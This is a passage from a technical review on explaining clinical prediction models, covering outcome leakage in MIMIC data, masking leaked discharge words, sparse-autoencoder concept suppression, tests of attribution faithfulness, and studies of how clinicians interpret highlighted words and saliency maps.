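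## Record templates, leaked outcomes and attribution to clinical concepts

When a model predicts a death from a MIMIC note, the saliency explanation might highlight the underscores that replace names. The model may have ignored the underscores, in which case the explanation is faulty. Or the model may have relied on them, for example because notes with many names record long talks with relatives and it has learned that such notes often precede a death. The explanation is then accurate, and the fault is in the model. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the highlights alone, because they look the same in both.

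### Why strange words are worth keeping

Deleting the underscores from many notes would distinguish the two cases. If the predictions change more than they do when other neutral text is deleted, the model relies on a shortcut and needs retraining. If the predictions don't change, the scoring method is probably at fault.

Attention weights complicate checking an explanation by deleting the highlighted words. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) studied a medical coding model whose attention highlighted "and" for the code for postoperative wound infection. When the researchers decomposed the model's vector for "and", they found a component for failed wound healing, which the model had presumably picked up from nearby words. Of the function words that received high attention, 91% had a strong component linked to the relevant code. The criterion was lenient, because each component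 could match any of ten codes, but the method did better than the alternatives they tried. Deleting "and" from such a note might not change the prediction, even though the model uses the information it stores there.

Words with no clear medical relevance deserve a check. "Sepsis" could appear on the list of a good model or a bad one, whereas underscores suggest a fault somewhere. Display filters remove these odd entries. Filtering made Miok and colleagues' lists look more medical, but it didn't change the classifier or remove any shortcut it had learned. Developers should audit the unfiltered list, even if clinicians see only the filtered one.

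In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important feature in a model that predicts death in hospital from diagnosis codes. They suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code indicates a low risk. They did not test this idea, but they would not have arrived at it from a list restricted to serious diagnoses.

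### Sensible words that give away the outcome

Other shortcuts look reasonable. Ramadan and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict death using the codes from 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes. All three reached an AUROC of at least 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.) In one model, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220 and the code for brain death by about 113.

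A clinician who saw both codes highlighted would approve of them. But the hospital finalises its codes only after discharge, so nobody could use them to predict a death during the stay. This is outcome leakage, in which the input contains information that would not yet exist at the time of prediction. Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted events within the same admission used that admission's codes.

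Events near the end of a stay leak the outcome in the same way. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, predicted in-hospital death from coded MIMIC-IV events. The AUROC was 0.975 using events from the whole stay, which can include orders for comfort care, and 0.914 using only events from the first 48 hours.

A time limit doesn't remove everything clinicians already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcome leakage from clinical judgement already in the record. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test, and a model can legitimately use that order to predict sepsis, but its success then doesn't show that it could have warned the doctor first. The paper cites an early sepsis warning model from the records company Epic, whose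 AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the evaluation also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. In a similar comparison, an updated version's AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that such exclusions also change which patients remain, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the clinicians contributed.

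The same question applies to Bakumenko and colleagues' mortality lists, which include "poor prognosis" and "transfer to step-down". Both phrases report a clinician's assessment. A nurse can't tell, even from a perfectly faithful highlight, whether the model's prediction adds new information or repeats what the team wrote.

### Masking words that announce a discharge

In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Bow and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery, as happened in 438 of 1,956 hospital stays. For these patients the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, but even those contained phrases such as "likely home tomorrow". They used word scores to find such leaks and then retrained the model without them.

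The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a clinical version of BERT on the notes without removing any words.
2. Score every token in the training notes with SHAP and average the absolute scores.
3. Mask tokens that were in the top 1% of scores and also on a prepared list of discharge words, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Retrain the model on the masked notes with the same settings.

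The table compares the two models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model gave fewer false alarms but found 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%. Its probabilities were more accurate on average. SHAP now gave less weight to discharge words and more to descriptions of pain and physical function.

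In a follow-up, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that there was no comparison with masking random words, so some of the change may come from masking in general. The model may also infer a masked word from its neighbours. In the paper's example, the software masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "home", which is still a strong hint.

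The prepared list is a larger weakness because SHAP could only confirm words that the researchers already suspected. An unexpected token with a very high score would have stayed in the notes. The date rule may have created such a token. For longer stays, the researchers excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. As described, this rule could leave in notes from several days after surgery. "Postoperative day 2" would then reveal that the patient had not gone home on day 1, and removing discharge words would not remove that phrase.

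It is also debatable whether to remove "likely home tomorrow". A surgeon who writes it on the day of the operation is making a forecast from information available that day. A hospital should probably use that forecast if it wants to plan its beds, but should remove it if it wants a second opinion on the surgeon's judgement.

Cho and colleagues also report that after masking, three of four models that combined notes with other records predicted no next-day discharges. They attribute this to the masking, but the results before and after don't seem to come from comparable data. About 22% of patients in the earlier evaluation went home the next day. In the later one, the three models predicted a longer stay for everyone and were right 96% of the time, so only about 4% of patients went home the next day.

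### Splitting the model's state into concepts

Templates are harder to remove with a word list because a section header or a row of dashes may contain no suspicious words. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that models learn associations from templates and automatically imported text, and that these associations fail at other hospitals. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, look for such associations inside the model. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), suppresses features that respond to formatting and scores the remaining features for each prediction.

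CAST relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At token *t*, the model's state is a list of numbers *h*ₜ. The autoencoder approximates it as

*h*ₜ ≈ Σ *z*ₜⱼ *d*ⱼ + a constant

where *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *z*ₜⱼ is how strongly the feature is active at that token. Mu and Chen trained autoencoders on 200,000 MIMIC notes. The dictionary had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at any token. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as palliative care or a line break.

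A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then used the ten passages that most activated each feature to describe it, categorise it and judge whether it was related to death within 30 days. Mu and Chen ran this three times. They suppressed a feature only if, in all three runs, the model classed it as a formatting artefact or a trace of removed names and dates, and judged it unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that the model had classed as artefacts in at least one run met this standard.

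During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts the suppressed features from the state and passes on the rest:

*h̃*ₜ = *h*ₜ − Σ *z*ₜⱼ *d*ⱼ, summed over the suppressed features

The later layers learn to predict death from *h̃*ₜ. Once training is complete, each feature gets a signed score for each note. With *s* as the log-odds of death, the score is

*A*ⱼ = Σ *z*ₜⱼ ⟨∂*s*/∂*h̃*ₜ, *d*ⱼ⟩, summed over all tokens *t*

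The inner product, written with angle brackets, is the slope of *s* in the direction of the feature. Suppose a feature for home oxygen is active at two tokens, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.0 and slopes of 0.10 and 0.04. Its score is 2.0 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.04 = +0.24, so removing the feature should lower the log-odds of death by about 0.24. This is gradient times input again, applied to features instead of embedding numbers.

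Mu and Chen checked the approximation on 30 notes by removing about 180 features from each, one at a time. The rank correlation between the scores and the true changes was 0.976, which is strong evidence that the ranking is right for single removals. The estimated sizes of the changes were less accurate, with errors averaging 38% of the true change. The check excluded predictions below 5% or above 95%. It also didn't remove features together, so it could miss redundant ones.

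### What suppression changed

The task was to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital from 49,832 discharge notes, about 3.7% of them for patients who died. The results were mixed, as two of the settings show. "Text removal" means deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and training | AUROC | F1, cutoff of 0.5 | F1, tuned cutoff | Brier score |
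|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT (layer 11), ordinary | 0.832 | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.091 |
| ClinicalBERT, text removal | 0.855 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| ClinicalBERT, CAST | 0.858 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| Clinical-Longformer (layer 8), ordinary | 0.856 | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.151 |
| Clinical-Longformer, text removal | 0.837 | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.130 |
| Clinical-Longformer, CAST | 0.853 | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.082 |

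ClinicalBERT ranked patients almost as well with the artefacts deleted from the text as it did with CAST. Across the eight settings that Mu and Chen tested for significance, CAST significantly improved AUROC in four and F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 in five. When each model had its own tuned cutoff, none of the gains in F1 was significant. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from probabilities that better suit a cutoff of 0.5, rather than from telling patients apart better.

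The Brier score improved in seven of the eight settings but stayed poor. Predicting the average risk for every patient would score about 0.035, better than any model in the study. Training gave extra weight to deaths, which were rare, and this probably inflated the predicted risks.

Another experiment supports the labels as a group. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Performance improved when they blocked the artefacts and fell when they blocked the mortality-related features.

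Mu and Chen tested under changed conditions on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, without further training. With CAST, Clinical-Longformer's F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.331, while its AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.843. Mu and Chen acknowledge that this is not a test of distribution shift. Both collections come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, and the autoencoders' training data included 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. A template shortcut would matter most at a hospital with different templates, and nobody has tested CAST at one.

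### Wrong labels and unstable features

Mu and Chen's main table labels one of the top features "COPD exacerbation", but their appendix describes the same feature as worsening symptoms in general and gives the sample passage "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, / drainage". That looks like the standard advice on when to call the doctor, which patients without lung disease also receive. A clinician who reads "COPD exacerbation, +0.15" will assume that the model found a flare-up of lung disease.

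The highest positive score in the appendix, +0.21, belongs to a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. The main table omits this feature, although it scores higher than any feature listed there. It may be the most useful entry for an audit. The model may have learned something from the physical examination template, or the average score may be misleading. A feature for clinical improvement also counts towards a prediction of death, at +0.09.

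Some template text also remained after the suppression. The header "major surgical or invasive procedure" has a score of −0.12. The strongest evidence against death, at −0.29, is a feature for walking independently, whose sample passage is the standard line "activity status: ambulatory - independent". This line is both template text and a real clinical finding. To find out whether the model uses the template format or the finding, developers could rewrite the line as ordinary prose, or change "independent" to "bedbound" and keep the format.

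Having human experts choose the concepts doesn't fully solve the labelling problem. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, reports that curated clinical variables can also act as shortcuts if they are proxies for the label.

The dictionary may also change with each training run. Sainsbury and colleagues trained autoencoders from three random starting points on a small model of coded hospital records, and only 21% of the features recurred. The decomposition also lost useful information. On MIMIC-IV with a 48-hour limit, the features predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original internal state and 0.864 for simple counts of events. CAST avoids this loss by passing on whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, but it doesn't score that remainder, so a shortcut there could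 affect the prediction without appearing in the audit.

### Agreement and stability are not faithfulness

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used film reviews to test attribution scores for autoencoder features in GPT-2, a small language model. They trained a simple classifier on the features and scored 116 of them with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then changed each of these features inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

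For the non-linear classifier, the scoring methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28), and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not significant. Part of the gap may come from the design, because the scores explain the added classifier while the effects are GPT-2's. CAST scores and tests the same classifier, which may be why its check went much better. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between methods as proof of faithfulness.

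Among active features, SHAP scores for individual reviews had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effects (0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers), but scores averaged over many reviews had a negative correlation (−0.31 and −0.44). CAST's published rankings are also averages, so the +0.21 for a soft abdomen may not hold for any particular patient.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP identified the affected features well when they added a positive or negative clause (AUROC 0.792), but did hardly better than chance when they deleted the only emotional word (0.520). CAST's formula is more limited, because a feature that is inactive throughout a note always scores zero. If a missing finding raises the risk, CAST's scores can reflect that absence only through some other feature.

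Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, aimed for stability instead. Their classifier detects Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patients' test results and other records. They combined six scoring methods and trained a second network to produce similar scores that change little when the input changes slightly. Adding an autoencoder reduced the second network's instability score for patients with Alzheimer's from 5.05 to 1.62, but the score for a version of gradient times input barely changed, from 5.61 to 5.63. The paper describes gradient methods as nearly unaffected by the autoencoder in one section and reports highly significant gains for two of them in another, which can both be true if the gains are consistent but tiny.

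None of these measures tests whether the classifier used the highlighted text. Mamalakis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to judge the clinical relevance of the highlights. Without the autoencoder, the second network's highlights centred on artefacts such as instruction counts and label-like patterns. With it, they included signs of cognitive decline and demographic risk factors. Mamalakis and colleagues count this as an improvement in reliability, but the classifier was the same in both cases. If the classifier relied on the instruction counts, the highlights produced without the autoencoder were more faithful.

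## What clinicians take from highlighted words

Clinicians' approval of a highlight list is evidence that the list is plausible, but not that it is faithful or useful. A clinician may like an explanation, misjudge which words mattered most, trust the system more and still make the same decisions, so researchers have to measure approval, understanding, trust and decisions separately.

### Opinions of four displays

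Hou and Wang surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about a model that uses admission notes to predict death in hospital. The participants saw four kinds of explanation: words coloured according to LIME, passages highlighted according to attention weights, similar patients, and written rationales from a large language model.

The written rationales received the most positive comments. Sixteen participants called them intuitive and 15 called them accurate. But participants could compare a rationale only with the note, not with the classifier, so those who called the rationales accurate probably meant that they fitted the patient.

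LIME's coloured words also did well, and 14 participants said the highlights matched their own thinking. One approved of the highlighting of "intubated" and "unresponsive", and another was pleased that the patient's age had a darker shade. Most clinicians would pick out these details without a model. Hou and Wang had also screened out obviously wrong outputs before the survey, so participants saw better explanations than they would in practice.

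One participant complained that some highlighted words had nothing to do with the outcome, and two objected to highlights in parts of the note they considered irrelevant. The survey couldn't show whether the explanation or the model was at fault. Two participants wanted new passages instead of repeats of words already highlighted. The repeats are easier to fix because software can merge them into one entry.

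Hou and Wang did not measure whether any display improved decisions, and users' opinions can be a poor guide to whether one does. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), an experiment outside medicine, most participants in every group called the highlights helpful, but their task performance contradicted this for two of the highlighting methods, including SHAP.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar gap for a system tested in nephrology and obstetrics. Clinicians rated its feature-importance displays as very useful. Diagnostic accuracy was 10% higher with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.619). Only eight clinicians took part in that comparison, too few to tell whether the system improves accuracy.

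### How readers misjudge coloured words

Even perfectly faithful highlighting can mislead readers if they misjudge the shading. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* tested this with laypeople. In the main experiment, 50 people each read 150 sentences from English reviews, with words shaded in red. They were told that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

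The researchers assigned the shades at random, so a long word was no more likely to be dark than a short one, and any tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the readers. Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display, but several irrelevant factors also affected the ratings. The researchers found some of these effects again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 more English speakers who saw real integrated gradients scores.

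The last column of the table is inference, because none of the texts were clinical and none of the participants were recruited as clinicians.

| Factor | Effect on perceived importance | Possible effect in a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | In English, ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell | "No" and "nsr" seem less important than "intubated" in the same shade |
| Reader's own opinion | Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings | "Sepsis" seems important even when it is pale |
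| Sentence length | Words in longer sentences got lower ratings | A finding in a long narrative seems weaker than one in a short list |
| Capital letters | In German, words entirely in capitals got the highest ratings | "PE" stands out more than its score justifies |
| Experience with the display | Ratings rose as people saw more sentences | The same shade means more on the hundredth note than on the first |

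The influence of readers' own opinions is probably the most serious problem for clinicians. One participant gave a red-shaded full stop a low rating because they saw no reason for it to matter. Clinicians have much stronger expectations about medical words than laypeople have about punctuation. They may discount a highlighted underscore or section header for the same reason, even though it could be the best clue that the model relies on a shortcut.

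The researchers tried two remedies in the third experiment. The first replaced the shading with a bar for each word, so that long words no longer had a larger coloured area. This removed the effect of word length. The second used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words to compensate. This removed the drift in ratings over the session but replaced the effect of word length with a different one.

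Most of the other distortions remained under both remedies. The researchers had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to one another, since every bar had a visible zero and maximum, but people still did so. Adjusted colours also have a disadvantage for anyone auditing a model, because the shade no longer corresponds to the score.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a highlighted word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 laypeople to rate shaded words in Wikipedia sentences. When the shades were random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark word made an unrelated neighbour seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left, so it would be hard to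 correct for them in advance.

Clinical notes contain many such phrases. In "septic shock", a reader might attribute some of the influence of "septic" to "shock". These single-colour experiments did not include phrases such as "no fever", whose two words may have different colours. Joining the words of a phrase into one entry would avoid the problem whether or not their colours match.

A threshold may also discard information that readers could use. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) describes an experiment where people searched for target digits in an array with help from a fairly weak classifier. They did better when highlighting strength followed the classifier's confidence than when the software highlighted only digits above a cutoff of 0.5. This suggests keeping graded shades for the words that pass a threshold. It is weaker evidence against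 thresholds themselves, because a discharge summary with 2,000 shaded words would be much harder to read than an array of digits.

### Decisions with and without explanations

The best evidence on clinicians' decisions comes from medical imaging, where the explanation is a coloured map laid over a scan. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons, including trainees, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave a grade, which they could change after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a saliency map.

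The model was right on 88.0% of the scans. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the scan. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen SmoothGrad as the most faithful to the model.

| Information available | Average accuracy | Answers changed at this step | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% | – | – | – |
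| Scan and prediction | 87.7% | 44 | 36 | 8 |
| Scan, prediction and saliency map | 88.5% | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but adding the map did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.35). In a review of 51 imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report that 4 of the 13 decision changes prompted by explanations (31%) were wrong. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 61%, so this rate is poor evidence that saliency maps cause harm. The more informative result is that the maps changed only 13 of 759 decisions, for a net gain of five correct answers.

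The order of the steps may have hidden some of the benefit. The doctors had already answered twice before they saw a map, and people are often reluctant to revise an answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing different orders.

Interviews suggest another explanation. The maps showed where the model had found something important but not what it was or why it mattered. One doctor wondered whether a highlighted region meant dead tissue in the centre of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no highlight. Choosing the most faithful of 16 methods did not solve this. Word lists may do better, because a word is easier to interpret than a patch of a scan. "Lactate" at least names what the model responded to, but the reader still can't tell from that word alone whether the level was rising or normal.

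The doctors' trust followed a different pattern from their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, it averaged 5.3 at the start, and seeing the model's performance figures raised it to 6.7. Using the predictions and maps on all the scans then made no significant difference to the average, which ended at 6.6. About two thirds of the doctors wanted a map for fewer than 30% of the scans, while a fifth wanted one for more than 70%. They were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the model.

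In the wider imaging literature, Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. They also count 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions. That count overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes the neurosurgeon study, where most of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came from showing the prediction without an explanation.

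Some of the stronger studies in the review found that explanations did not improve clinicians' performance or made it worse. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians heatmaps with a model's readings of chest X-rays during routine care, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak tested explanations of increasing detail with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, and the more detailed ones lowered accuracy. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. Two of those found that explanations did, and two found that explanations made matters worse.

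The review excludes clinical text, so its results are only indirect evidence about highlighted words. They do show that a rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean a rise in accuracy.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

There seems to be no published trial in which clinicians made decisions with supporting and opposing words marked separately, although one may exist in the medical literature. Hou and Wang's LIME display used two colours, but their survey collected opinions rather than decisions.

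The closest study of decisions from clinical text used short passages instead of highlighted words. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches MIMIC-III records for evidence of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). A large language model writes a snippet of evidence from each relevant report. A smaller model scores each snippet separately and averages the scores to get the log-odds of each diagnosis. The system can therefore show exactly how each snippet raised or lowered the predicted risk, which gradient scores can't do for a word.

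Four clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tested three versions of the system on 24 cases. They read each record for about three minutes and judged how likely each diagnosis was. They then saw the model's predictions, followed by the snippets one at a time, each with the risk it implied. On average, they rated 38% of the full system's snippets as useful or very useful, compared with about 25% for the two simpler versions.

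The clinicians changed their judgement in seven instances. In two, they rated a condition more likely and it later appeared in the record. In the other five, they changed their rating of a condition that did not match the later diagnosis, and mostly rated it more likely too. The signed evidence therefore seems to have made the clinicians more suspicious in general, rather than better at telling who was ill. Seven instances are too few to be sure, and there was no control group, so the clinicians might have changed some of these answers just from rereading the record.

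In one of the two successful changes, the snippet described an irregular heartbeat and then stated that the patient was at risk of pulmonary oedema. It is unclear whether the clinician responded to the finding or to the language model's conclusion.

McInerney and colleagues asked the clinicians to judge mainly whether each snippet moved the risk in the right direction, because the sizes of the effects seemed inflated. The same precaution is sensible for word lists, since readers may be able to use a score's sign even when its size is unreliable, provided the sign is correct.

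Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that signed highlights, which show which label each word supports, help readers. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people tried to detect deceptive text with different kinds of assistance. Every kind that included signed highlights significantly improved accuracy over no assistance, while unsigned highlights did not improve it. These comparisons with no assistance don't prove that signed highlights beat unsigned ones, but they are consistent with the idea that people need to know which label a word supports.

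Ud Din and colleagues describe an imaging experiment by Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) in which ten clinicians received explanations both for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians were more accurate than with a standard single prediction, and their trust better matched how reliable the advice was. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region.

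A two-colour word list might encourage the same weighing of evidence, but this is an inference from a small study of a different display. The benefit would also depend on whether the opposing terms are worth considering. If the display always shows at least one opposing term, a trivial word such as "diet" could make a clinician doubt a correct warning.

A shared colour scale stops weak opposing terms from looking as influential as strong supporting ones, but it also makes the weak terms pale. Some participants in the 2022 perception experiments treated very pale words as if they had no colour, so readers might overlook the opposing terms. Bars that extend left and right from a common zero line might be easier to read, though nobody seems to have tested them with clinicians.

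Clinicians may also confuse a word's effect on the prediction with its medical meaning. If a display highlighted a mention of a soft abdomen in the colour for higher risk, as Mu and Chen's average scores would suggest, a clinician might assume the colour was a mistake or start to see a normal finding as a warning.

A trial could test whether showing opposing evidence helps clinicians by randomly assigning them to see the prediction alone, a list of supporting terms, or a list with supporting and opposing terms in different colours. It would need to include notes for which the prediction is wrong, since opposing evidence is shown mainly to help clinicians notice such errors. Swapping the colours on some lists would also test whether clinicians use the distinction between supporting and opposing terms. If they made the same decisions and gave the same ratings with the colours reversed, their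 approval of the original list would be weak evidence that they had understood it.
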